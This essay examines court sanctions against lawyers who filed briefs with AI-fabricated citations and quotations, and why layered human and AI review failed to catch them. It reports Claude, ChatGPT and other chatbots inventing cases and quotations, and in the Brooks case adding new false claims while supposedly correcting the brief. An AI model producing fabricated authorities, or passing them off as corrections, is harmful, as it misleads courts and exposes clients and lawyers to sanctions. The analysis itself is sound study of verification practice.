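In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a personal injury case in Louisiana, the plaintiff's lawyer, Paul Wilkins, had Claude write a brief and gave it to a law clerk, who found invented quotations but not all of the errors. Wilkins told Claude which quotations were wrong, asked for corrections, and filed the new version without reviewing it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces much of Judge Edwards's May 18, 2026 order in the case.

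The judge then found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP. He fined Wilkins $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course on using AI in legal work. Edwards (2026) had already granted part of the motion that the brief supported in *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC*, so the false quotations did not cause the whole motion to fail.

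The clerk reviewed only the first version. Once Claude had rewritten the quotations, the brief contained new claims that nobody had compared with a court decision. The clerk may also have missed some of the seven in the first draft. When a model edits the text after an independent check, the check loses its value for at least the passages that changed, and a lawyer can't safely assume that the model changed only what she asked it to.

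Wilkins knew by then that Claude had fabricated quotations in the brief, so he had much better reason to doubt the second version than the first, yet he checked it less. Edwards found it hard to understand how Wilkins could have trusted Claude to fix the brief. One explanation, consistent with the experiments on editing, is that an identified error looks like a task to finish, and the task seemed complete once Claude had returned a corrected brief. The order doesn't establish whether Wilkins thought of it this way.

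He promised that in future a person with a law degree would check every citation and quotation immediately before filing. The timing matters more than the law degree, since the clerk had already found errors that Wilkins had missed. The check only works if nobody sends the brief back to the model afterwards.

It is unclear whether this was an isolated lapse. Lowe's, the opposing party, accused the whole firm of habitually misquoting the law and asked the judge to widen his inquiry, according to Mealey's *Lowes Wants AI Sanction Order Expanded To Entire Firm, Citing ‘Systemic Issues’* (2026). Edwards, however, praised Wilkins for his candour.

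### Three rounds of automated checking

Steven Feldman gave the most elaborate account of using software to check a brief. In June 2025 he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims against his client, Affable Avenue, one of several defendants in a New York trademark case. Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, found at least 13 cited cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted.

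Judge Failla (2026), in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, questioned Feldman under oath. He said that he had found cases through Google and then put the brief through three rounds of review:

1. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, a legal research service with AI features.
2. He used Paxton AI, another legal tool, to check the citations.
3. He ran the brief through AI again.

Feldman admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. He could have used Westlaw or LexisNexis at a bar association library, but said he did not have time to go. When Failla said that about a quarter of his cases did not exist, he corrected the figure to 14 out of 60.

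Failla did not believe this account. Feldman claimed that the automated checks had introduced the errors and that he had mistaken them for corrections. She found his description incoherent and accepted only that AI had fabricated the citations. *Flycatcher* therefore doesn't establish that three rounds of AI review took place. Failla added that even if his account were true, Feldman would still have broken Rule 11 by citing cases he had not read.

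If the three rounds did take place and each independently caught half of the false citations, one in eight would have remained. The 14 that survived would then imply 112 false citations at the start, almost twice the total number of citations in the brief. If the brief instead began with 20 false citations, each of three independent rounds would have had to miss about 89% of those it saw to leave 14. Either each check caught very little, or the checks tended to miss the same citations, or Feldman was right that the software added errors. The order doesn't contain enough information to choose between these explanations.

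Feldman's next two filings also contained errors. In his written answer to the order to show cause, he attributed a quotation to *Mata* that came from a law firm's article about the case. He said he had used NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with a set of documents, to confirm that his text matched his information. Failla concluded that AI had generated the quotation from the start.

While waiting for his hearing, he filed a proposed reply brief that cited a nonexistent case called *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C.* He said he had put his citations in a spreadsheet and downloaded every case from the federal courts' online records except *Himmelstein*, which he said he already had.

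To show that his citation was real, Feldman submitted a screenshot of a Google Scholar search. The third result was a real case with almost the same name, but it had a different citation and concerned credit reporting, while his argument was about a New York consumer law. The first result was the case he should have cited, which his own earlier letter had cited correctly. A search that returns a similar name can seem to confirm an invented case, especially to someone who wants it to exist. Feldman would have seen that the third result was irrelevant if he had read it.

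In February 2026 Failla entered default judgment against Feldman's client, Affable, which lost the case without a decision on its defence. On October 9 she ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 for the work done on the matter by MacMull, the lawyer who had reported the errors. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), a law firm's account of both rulings, explains that she cut the fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman practises alone and had limited means.

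### Four chatbots and an unread brief

A California case, *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), provides firmer evidence of one model checking another's work. Amir Mostafavi, who represented a leasing agent in a dispute over pay, told the state appeal court that he wrote the first drafts of his briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and ran the results through other AI platforms to look for errors. He did not read the enhanced briefs before filing them. Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated.

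Unlike Failla, the California judges accepted Mostafavi's explanation of what he had done. They fined him $10,000 under state law, which places a similar duty on lawyers. He later described his final look at the brief to the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper: "I looked at the format, not the content".

*Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* (Mixon, 2025) identifies the checkers as Claude, Gemini and Grok. Mixon, a managing attorney at the same appeal court writing in a personal capacity, argues that each saw properly formatted citations and had no way to detect that they were false, so the platforms reinforced each other's fabrications. His explanation fits the evidence that models judge claims poorly without the source, but the court's opinion doesn't confirm it or record what Mostafavi asked the platforms, whether they could search, or what they replied.

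One of the platforms may have flagged a false quotation. A warning would have been useless if Mostafavi didn't read it, or if a later platform rewrote the passage and added a new error. It is safer to conclude that running a brief through several chatbots did not protect a lawyer who read neither the authorities nor the final text than to conclude that AI can't verify AI, which Mixon says the case taught Mostafavi. Models that look up citations in a database have caught most fabrications in tests.

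Mostafavi's case also shows how quickly a lawyer can lose track of his own work. He wrote the first drafts himself, so he presumably knew what they argued. After ChatGPT revised them, the briefs contained quotations he had never seen in any judgment, and he signed them without reading the revised text.

### Filings without a real check

Some sanctioned filings resemble failures of review inside the same tool but are not evidence of them. In *LiveVideo*, a New York federal case, one of the plaintiff's filings still contained a chatbot's remark to its user, beginning "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026), which traces three rulings in the case, reports that the plaintiff's lawyer had let other people use his login to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. He later admitted that he had not prepared,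 reviewed or filed at least one motion.

Anyone who read that passage with moderate care would have noticed the remark, so the rulings are evidence about lawyers who do not read the filings submitted under their names.

The penalty in *LiveVideo* had other causes too. In June 2026 the court awarded the defendants $85,056 in fees and costs under its inherent power and a federal law against needlessly multiplying proceedings, not under Rule 11. The plaintiff had kept filing motions that an earlier order prohibited and that repeated arguments the court had already rejected. According to Greenberg Traurig, the signs of AI drafting supported the finding of bad faith. The plaintiff's brief opposing the award also contained invented citations.

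In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, another New York federal case, the lawyer, Tricia Lindsay, claimed to have done exactly what *Park v. Kim* requires. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* reproduces Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein's order. He had asked Lindsay for a complete description of how she drafted two briefs that cited nonexistent cases. She described her "typical" process, in which she manually compared case names, docket numbers and citations with the primary sources and verified that the cases supported her arguments.

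Gorenstein said it was obviously false that this had happened, because looking up any of the invented citations would have immediately shown that it was invented. He found that Lindsay had used an AI program and failed to check its citations, and he fined her $2,500. After his first order to show cause, she filed an appeal brief with two more invented citations.

Lindsay suggested that the AI features of LexisNexis might have produced the citations, and Gorenstein replied that there was no evidence of an established research platform inventing cases. He had good reason to reject her explanation, since she offered no example. But it is risky to assume that such platforms don't invent cases, because Magesh and colleagues found fabricated or unsupported content in commercial legal tools. Gorenstein's finding about the missing check doesn't depend on this point, because a lookup would have exposed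 the citations wherever they came from.

It is not known whether Lindsay asked a model to check the briefs, looked up a few citations, or did nothing. She could describe a sound procedure without having followed it, so an organisation can learn little from a log in which reviewers describe their usual procedure.

### What a lookup would have found

The judges traced many of the false claims to their supposed sources. These examples come from the opinions by Castel and Failla and from *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.*

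| Case | Claim in the filing | What the source shows | Check needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* is at 925 F.3d 1339 | The citation belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*, from a different appeals court | Look up the citation |
| *Flycatcher* | *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C.* is at 908 F.3d 49 | The page belongs to a criminal appeal, *United States v. Camara* | Look up the citation |
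| *Flycatcher* | A quotation about dishonest lawyers comes from *Mata* | The words do not appear in *Mata* | Search the judgment for the words |
| *Noland* | *Heckert v. MacDonald* refers to "frivolous litigation tactics" | The case is real, but the words "frivolous" and "tactics" do not appear in it | Search the judgment for the words |
| *Noland* | *Peake v. Underwood* calls a second motion without new facts or law frivolous | The case is real but does not discuss second motions | Read the judgment |

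Looking up the citation exposes the first two errors but not the other three, which name real cases. Most of the cases to which Mostafavi attributed his quotations were real, so a tool that only confirmed their existence would have passed most of the 21 fabricated quotations. Searching for the quoted words would have caught them, but someone has to read the case to discover that a lawyer has used a real quotation to support the wrong point.

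Lack of access made checking harder but did not prevent it. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and see the decision. Feldman knew of the library, and opposing briefs already contained the correct citation for *Himmelstein*. Feldman pointed out that some unreported decisions are hard to find without a paid database, but the *Himmelstein* decision he needed was not one of them. Failla responded to his wider complaint by saying that a lawyer who can't verify a citation should leave it out.

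### What the penalties respond to

The size of a penalty does not reliably show how badly a lawyer checked a filing. Wilkins filed a brief he had good reason to distrust and paid $1,000. Mostafavi asked models to check a brief, filed it without reading it, and paid $10,000. The two courts applied different rules, and both considered how the lawyers behaved afterwards.

How the lawyers behaved after their errors were found often mattered more than the original mistake. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers in *Mata* had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca questioned their cases. Failla said Feldman's repeated errors were a significant reason for entering judgment against his client. The California judges called their $10,000 fine conservative because Mostafavi had expressed remorse and said he had not meant to mislead them.

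Checking a model's output inside the same tool and apologizing later can have consequences beyond a fine. The clients in these cases were also at risk, and Affable lost its chance to defend itself even though Failla attributed the misconduct to its lawyer. Under Rule 11, a law firm is normally responsible for its lawyers' violations too. The number of false claims each method let through would be a more useful measure of failure than the fine, but the orders rarely record how many the draft originally contained.

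### Counting the errors that courts caught

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, has been collecting court documents that contain AI fabrications since April 2023. In mid-June 2026, The Straits Times reported that his database held 1,600 examples from 35 countries. The United States accounted for 1,116, followed by Canada with 173, Australia with 74 and Britain with 59. The public tracker that Demir consulted in October listed 2,203 matters. This suggests the total has kept growing, although the two counts may use different criteria.

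The examples range from invented cases and quotations to plagiarised arguments and outdated advice. The public contributes to the database, so coverage probably depends partly on where its contributors look. It is useful evidence that courts in many countries have met the problem, but it can't measure how often people who use AI file false claims. The number of recorded cases depends on several things at once:

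recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with a false claim × share of those that someone catches × share of those that reach the database

The Straits Times also reported that fabrications had increased eightfold in a year, according to Charlotin's data. If four times as many filings used AI, and judges and opposing lawyers became twice as likely to catch and report an error, the count would rise eightfold even if the error rate stayed the same. Better models could even have lowered the error rate while the count rose. The count also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and a misdescribed holding from a real case is probably harder to notice than a citation to a case that doesn't exist.

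The database also has no count of filings without errors. Some lawyers must have asked a model to correct a brief and filed the result unread, but it happened to contain no errors, so no judge asked how they had checked it. Suppose 90% of sanctioned lawyers had relied on AI to check their work. That would be strong evidence against the method if only 10% of all lawyers using AI checked that way, but almost no evidence if 90% did.

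The missing figures also make the database less useful for comparing tools. AFP reported that the data suggest specialised legal tools are more reliable than mainstream chatbots such as ChatGPT, which appear most often. They may be, but ChatGPT would also appear more often if more people used it. A comparison would require the number of filings people prepared with each tool.

The 1,600 examples also include cases in which people represented themselves, so a law firm can't use the total to estimate how often its own reviewers would miss a false citation.

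## When several people review and none opens the source

Two lawyers handled the brief in *Mata v. Avianca*. Schwartz took its cases from ChatGPT, and LoDuca read it for flow and grammar before signing it. Organisations often add a second reader like LoDuca, or even a third, to catch one person's mistakes. If none of them opens the sources, they are all doing inside review, even if they never saw the chat that produced the draft.

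### What the later readers receive

In a patent dispute between Lexos Media and the retailer Overstock, five lawyers signed two briefs for Lexos that contained invented quotations. One brief also cited a case that doesn't exist. All five had to explain themselves under penalty of perjury. Judge Julie Robinson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas sets out their accounts in the *Memorandum and Order* (2026).

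Sandeep Seth, a lawyer with over thirty years' experience, wrote the faulty passages. He had asked ChatGPT for supporting cases, at one point telling it to take the role of a judge and write an order rejecting Overstock's motion. His co-signers did much less:

- Michael Doell, a junior lawyer at another firm, added exhibit numbers to Seth's draft and suggested small typographical corrections.
- Christopher Joe, the lead lawyer, and Kenneth Kula, a senior colleague, signed without reading either brief.
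- David Cooper, the local lawyer in Kansas, read both briefs in full on the day they were due.

Cooper explained that none of the quotations or citations "drew [his] attention", so he didn't check them. On an earlier brief in the same case, he had noticed an incomplete citation, found the decision and corrected the reference. He was evidently able and willing to look up a case, but only when something on the page prompted him. The citation for the case ChatGPT invented, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, looked complete, with a docket number, a Westlaw number, a page and a date.

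Seth knew where the cases had come from, but according to the declarations, none of the other four did. Doell's corrections made one of the briefs slightly tidier but no more accurate. By the time the briefs reached Cooper, they looked like the finished work of an experienced patent lawyer.

Cooper said he had relied on both Seth and Doell for the accuracy of the citations, but Doell said nobody expected him to review the case law in Seth's draft. Robinson accepted that Doell's superiors had put him in an untenable position.

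Seth may have made a similar mistake about his own work. He said he had meant to check the citations before filing but didn't, either because he thought he already had or because he was distracted by caring for two dying relatives. Two paragraphs with invented quotations attributed to three real cases had carried over from one brief into the other.

### Why more readers can mean fewer lookups

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each person in a group to do less because others share the duty. If this effect is strong enough, adding reviewers makes it less likely that anyone checks.

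Suppose a lawyer who knows she is the only reviewer opens the cited cases for 80% of briefs. For the other 20%, nobody opens them. Her firm then replaces her with three reviewers, each of whom opens the cases for only 30% of briefs because they expect the others to do it. If they decide independently, nobody opens the cases for 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, of briefs. With n reviewers who each look with probability q, the share that nobody checks is

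(1 − q)ⁿ

To match the single lawyer, each of three reviewers would have to open the cases for at least 42% of briefs, and each of five for at least 28%. The result could easily be worse than this formula predicts, because a citation that looked fine to the first reviewer will probably look fine to the next.

These percentages are invented, and we can't tell from court records how strong the effect is in practice. Lawyers facing a penalty also have a reason to say they trusted a colleague. But a Mississippi case shows that a document can carry four signatures without anyone having checked it.

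Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, over legal fees. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer wrote the briefs and a local lawyer also signed them. Both writers used AI tools and didn't verify the cases the tools produced. Judge Sharion Aycock's *Sanctions Order* of June 8, 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, describes all four lawyers' roles.

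Withers's local lawyer, Shauncey Ridgeway, received drafts from her co-counsel, Kathleen Wilson, and discussed their substance with her but did not review the citations. The city's local lawyer, Mark McClinton, didn't see the two faulty briefs before his co-counsel, Kathryn Williams, filed them. He had let her put his signature on earlier papers that he hadn't read, and she put it on these briefs too. He also didn't read the briefs when the court's system notified him of the filings. Neither local lawyer knew that a co-counsel was using AI.

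Williams's firm required its lawyers to verify the output of its research software, but Williams, a partner, did not. The software was new to the firm, and Aycock found that Williams knew it was not designed to cover Mississippi law.

The opposing lawyer normally has a strong motive to find mistakes in a brief, but this safeguard apparently failed too. Wilson's brief replied to one in which Williams had cited a nonexistent case, yet all four lawyers first learned from the judge that their own filings contained false citations. If each side uses a model to answer the other's brief, both can argue at length without anyone opening the cases.

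Aycock fined the lawyers between $1,000 and $3,500 each and removed all four from the case. She had already cancelled the trial.

### From a brief into a court order

In Georgia, a judge's ruling cited invented cases from a lawyer's filing. Nimat Shahid had asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before giving notice of the case through a publication. Diana Lynch, the husband's lawyer, filed a response with seven citations, none of which appears to refer to a real case. The trial court then rejected Shahid's request in an order that relied on two of them.

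In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Judge Watkins (2025) observes that Lynch appears to have prepared the order herself, though the appeal court made no finding about who or what put the false cases in it. American trial judges often ask one side to draft an order for them to sign. If that happened here, the trial judge received the false cases in a document already written as the court's own decision. Watkins doesn't describe what the trial judge checked, but an attempt to open either case should have failed.

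The judge's signature made the false cases harder to challenge. People expect a lawyer's brief to be one-sided, but they expect a court to have checked the law in its own order. Appeal courts also start from a legal presumption that the trial court followed the law, and without a transcript of the hearing they ordinarily can't review its findings of fact. There was no transcript in this case, so Lynch argued that the findings should stand.

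Shahid overcame the presumption because she pointed out in her appeal brief that both cases were fictitious. The appeal court vacated the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. Lynch never answered the point about the false cases. Eleven of the 15 citations in her own appeal brief were to fictitious or irrelevant cases, and the court imposed the maximum penalty of $2,500.

The presumption has a practical purpose, since appeal courts can't rehear every case. But it also means an appeal court can rely on a check that nobody made, unless one of the parties finds the error.

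### Assigning the check to someone

Making one person responsible for checking citations should reduce confusion about who does it, but it did not prevent the errors in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case in which a senior partner signed a brief with fabricated quotations. According to Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026), he attributed the failure to catch them to an oversight in a paralegal's citation check. The paralegal could have skipped some citations or confirmed only that the cases existed, and nobody could have told which from the partner's signature.

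After the opposing lawyers complained, the partner filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks around the invented quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. This made the remaining errors harder to find, because searching the judgments for the quoted words would no longer expose them. The opposing lawyers had to write to the court again, and the partner replied that the cases were real and supported his arguments.

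A brief that arrives late is even harder to check. Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over AI-generated authorities in a brief, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, took responsibility for the errors but said he had received the brief at the last minute. In Kansas, Cooper had also received his briefs on the day they were due. Neither lawyer stopped the errors, but Robinson did sanction Cooper.

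### Peer review and patent examination

A scientific paper may also have many authors, any of whom could check its references, before a conference sends it to peer reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, contained at least two references that a model had probably invented.

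Peer reviewers mainly judge whether the research is sound and new, and they may assume that the authors have read the works they cite. A co-author might assume the same about whoever wrote the paragraph. Acceptance at a good conference can then make a false reference look more reliable to later readers, even though nobody has checked it.

Some peer reviews may involve little human reading. Naito cites another estimate that AI alone wrote 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. An editor who receives three reviews may therefore have fewer than three human opinions. The two models that Alharbi tested missed most of the errors planted in such papers, so a generated review is a poor substitute for having a person compare the text with its evidence.

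Workload gives reviewers another reason to skip the sources. Naito describes the limit with a simple inequality. Let V be the number of items submitted in a given period, L the time it takes to review one properly, and C the reviewers' total available time. They can review everything properly only if

V × L ≤ C

Suppose a conference has 1,000 hours of reviewing time and receives 200 papers that each need five hours. Ten of the papers contain a false reference, and the reviewers catch eight. The next year it receives 400 papers, 20 of them with a false reference, but still has only 1,000 hours. If the reviewers now catch only 40% of the faulty papers, they will again catch eight. An organiser who counts only the errors found would not see that the number missed had risen from two to 12.

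Naito also cites research on patent examiners, who get less time for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Because this search is an independent check, the research is fairly direct evidence that people under time pressure look things up less.

Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. In Naito's model, if the total workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewing time postpones the point at which reviewers fall behind by 2.6 years. Naito presents the model's inequality as an untested hypothesis, and the 30% is only an example. The calculation also assumes that the new reviewers review properly. If they only read and sign what others have passed, they add nothing to the reviewing time that the model counts.

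### Who found the errors

The people who caught the false citations had not helped to write or approve the text.

| Case | Who found the errors | How |
|---|---|---|
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* | The judge | She could not locate six cited cases |
| *Shahid v. Esaam* | Shahid's side, and later the appeal judges | Her brief identified two fictitious cases; the judges searched for a further one by name, citation and holding |
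| *Lexos v. Overstock* | Overstock's lawyers, and later the judge | The lawyers listed the errors in a table; the judge compared the citations with the decisions and searched court records and Westlaw |
| *Leiske v. Kidd* | The opposing lawyers | They identified false citations and quotations in a reply brief |

Opposing lawyers and judges also needed the sources for their own work. Overstock's lawyers had to answer the cases that Lexos cited, and a judge has to know what a case held before she can follow it. A co-signer like Cooper can finish his task without opening any of them. The opponents also had an incentive to check, because exposing a false citation damages the other side's argument, and they could work quickly. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* records that the reply brief exposing the false citations came five days after the faulty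 brief.

The rulings give only limited support for the idea that the people who caught the fabrications did so because they looked the sources up. These rulings cover errors that a court has confirmed, and the usual way to confirm that a case doesn't exist is to search for it, so almost any fabrication in them will involve a lookup at some point. Overstock's lawyers, for example, might have noticed that something seemed odd before they opened the cases.

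Comparing people who read the same text is more informative. Cooper read Lexos's briefs from beginning to end and noticed no errors, while Overstock's lawyers compiled a table of errors in one of those briefs. Cooper and the lawyers had different motives, though, so looking up the sources may not fully explain why only the lawyers found errors.

Ridgeway had discussed Wilson's drafts with her before filing and found no false citations. After the judge raised the problem, Ridgeway had every citation and legal proposition in Withers's filings analysed, which turned up further misstatements of the law, a fake quotation, and a second appearance of one of the invented cases. She was more suspicious by then, which must have helped, but she could not have identified the fake quotation by suspicion alone.

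Aycock's *Order to Show Cause* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, 2025) required the lawyers to bring two copies of each of the six cases to a hearing. Before the hearing, both sides admitted that the citations came from unverified AI use. Asking for copies is a better test than asking whether someone checked. But the lawyers in *Mata* responded to a similar demand by filing generated excerpts, so the person asking still has to compare the copies with a court record or legal database.

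The judges had an advantage over an ordinary reader, because a judge might recognise a false citation to her own work from memory. The docket number of the invented *Hockett* case belonged to a Social Security appeal that Robinson had handled. One of the invented Mississippi cases was probably supposed to be one of Aycock's own decisions, because its docket number contained the letters "SA", as does the number of Withers's case. Aycock, however, attributed the discovery to a failed search.

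### Errors that readers notice without a search

Readers can recognize some machine-written text by its flaws. In the *LiveVideo* case, Magistrate Judge Moses identified signs of AI drafting before the ruling on fabricated cases. Greenberg Traurig reports that she noted odd formatting, jumbled sentences, incomprehensible paragraphs and random quotations from irrelevant cases, as well as the chatbot's leftover remark. She had good reason to distrust the filing, but she couldn't tell from these signs which citations were false.

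*Shahid* is a better example of what an expert can catch by reading. Lynch's appeal brief cited *Johnson v. Johnson*, a supposed Georgia decision that awarded legal fees for an appeal under a particular statute. Georgia courts had held for more than 30 years that the statute doesn't allow this. A judge who knew that rule could reject the claim without searching for the case.

Reviewers who rely on their knowledge of the law can catch a fake citation only when the model gets the law wrong. Williams defended her Mississippi briefs by insisting that they stated the law correctly, even though the cases were not real. Aycock gave her no credit for this. If Williams was right about the law, a reader who knew it well would have found nothing to object to and might have felt more confident in the citations.

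In a similar error, Lexos's brief attributed a sentence about testing expert evidence through cross-examination to *United States v. Rodriguez-Felix*, which does not contain it. The sentence comes from *Daubert*, the Supreme Court's well-known decision on expert evidence. A lawyer who recognised the words as a court's would still have missed the false citation.

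## Whether the fault lies with the reviewer or with the way the work is arranged

Scott Schlegel, a judge on the American Bar Association's AI task force, treats it as simple negligence when lawyers file invented cases. "Just do your job and read the cases," he told the news agency AFP in February 2026, in remarks that The Straits Times printed. Many researchers who study how people work with machines disagree. They say that a reviewer with fluent text, little time and a duty to approve it will predictably miss errors, and that blaming the reviewer leaves the cause in place.

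### A simple duty

Schlegel's position is strong when the output is easy to check. Several sanctioned lawyers could have looked up their citations, and opposing lawyers and judges found fabrications that the signing lawyers had missed.

A lawyer also has more control over her workload than many reviewers do, because she can leave out any case she has no time to read. An unchecked brief harms people who have no such choice. Judge Linda Kevins of New York's state trial court warned in January 2026 that fabrications waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court. They can also damage the reputations of judges whose names appear on invented opinions. If a heavy workload excused the lawyer, her opponent would end up checking her citations.

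UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* takes the same strict view, that the burden "remains with the lawyer who signs the brief". This settles who should check, but telling lawyers that they are responsible won't necessarily make them check.

### A predictable failure

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In her comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

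Ben Green reviewed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people can't provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. Green would instead require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before adopting a system.

The experiments on automation bias support the claim that capable people often follow wrong suggestions. Elish's claim about blame fits a reviewer best when someone else sets the volume, the deadline and the tools. Doell, the junior lawyer in the Lexos case, had little say over a senior lawyer's brief. Mostafavi chose his own tools and filed a brief he hadn't read, so it is hard to see him as a bystander.

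### What full checking costs

A generated draft saves time only if

G + s × n × m < W

W is the time to research and write the document by hand, and G is the time to generate and edit a draft. The draft contains n claims, the reviewer checks a share s of them, and each check takes time m.

Take a hypothetical brief with 40 citations that would take ten hours to write by hand and one hour to generate and edit:

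| Check on every citation | Time for each | Total checking time | Time saved overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 9 hours |
| Confirm that the case exists | 1 minute | 40 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Read the relevant passage | 10 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Read the whole judgment | 20 minutes | 13 hours 20 minutes | None; it takes 4 hours 20 minutes longer |

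With these numbers, generating the draft saves no time if each check takes more than 13.5 minutes. The ten hours of writing by hand already included reading cases, so a lawyer who generates the draft and then checks it fully has mostly moved that reading to the end.

The effort of checking is a poor excuse for citing a case that doesn't exist. It better explains why reviewers miss misdescribed holdings, since they have to read at least part of the judgment to catch the error.

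Fines may also be too small to change this calculation. Suppose the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, and checking only that the cases in a brief exist leaves a 2% chance of a $10,000 fine. Reading the passages would take six more hours, worth $1,800, and would avoid an expected fine of at most $200. The fine would have to exceed $90,000 for the reading to save her money. She may well care more about her reputation, her client and her conscience than about the fine.

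Who pays for the checking depends on how the firm charges. According to Briefpoint, a legal software vendor, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 lets lawyers bill only for the time they spend using AI tools. If that time includes verification, a client on an hourly rate pays for it. Under a fixed fee, the firm benefits from any time it saves, so each hour of checking reduces that benefit.

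### When drafts multiply

Software companies have better data on reviewing than law firms do, because their tools record it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, and by then it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

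| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

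These figures count against the idea that the reviewers simply became lazy. The number of pull requests with a commented human review appears to have risen by about two-thirds, because volume grew 3.1-fold while the commented share fell to 21/39 of its earlier level. People were writing more reviews, but code was arriving faster than they could comment on it. An approval without comments doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a careful reader may find nothing to say.

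Reviewers didn't simply approve the AI-written code they saw, either. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were about as likely as the others to get a human review, after adjustment for size. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to a decision.

The lighter review did no obvious damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and bug fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. He and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss many defects. The result may also be weak evidence about legal briefs, because a company can run a program to see whether it breaks, which it can't do with a brief.

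The study covers one company with generous AI budgets. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and the figures on reviewing only describe a trend, so the study can't prove that the target caused the decline in human review. The company measured its success by counting merged requests, which captured the extra output but not the change in who was checking it.

Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that rising volume may lead developers to use AI for reviewing. In the accompanying survey, 79% of respondents had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. A reviewer who is short of time may ask a model what a change does and spend less time reading it.

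The evidence from open-source projects, which let outsiders contribute code, is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI were formally reviewed by another person, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

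*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests produced jointly by a person and an AI tool closed without an explicit review. Developers with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. Overload alone doesn't explain this, because maintainers who are short of time have the most reason to spend it on outsiders' work. At least some of these projects seem to have allocated their limited review time badly.

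### What people say they check

Most people already know that generative AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, 70% of whom said that it did so at least sometimes. The researchers work for Google and the Ad Council, which makes public-information campaigns.

The survey also asked people to say in their own words whether, why and how they checked the output. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 669 (75%) said they checked it at least sometimes, but only 226 (25%) mentioned comparing it with other sources. More people may have done this without saying so, but some of the other methods, such as reading for tone and grammar, were plainly forms of inside review.

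Another 99 people said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that such people may skip the check when the only errors are hard to spot. One respondent, whose employer required staff to check every response, did so by running suspect ones through another tool.

Many of those who didn't check had sensible reasons. Some used AI only for entertainment or unimportant tasks. Others trusted it, or said that checking would defeat the purpose of a tool they used to save time. These answers suggest that people skip checking more because it doesn't seem worth the effort than because they don't know the risk. The answers are self-reported, though, and people probably overstate how often they check.

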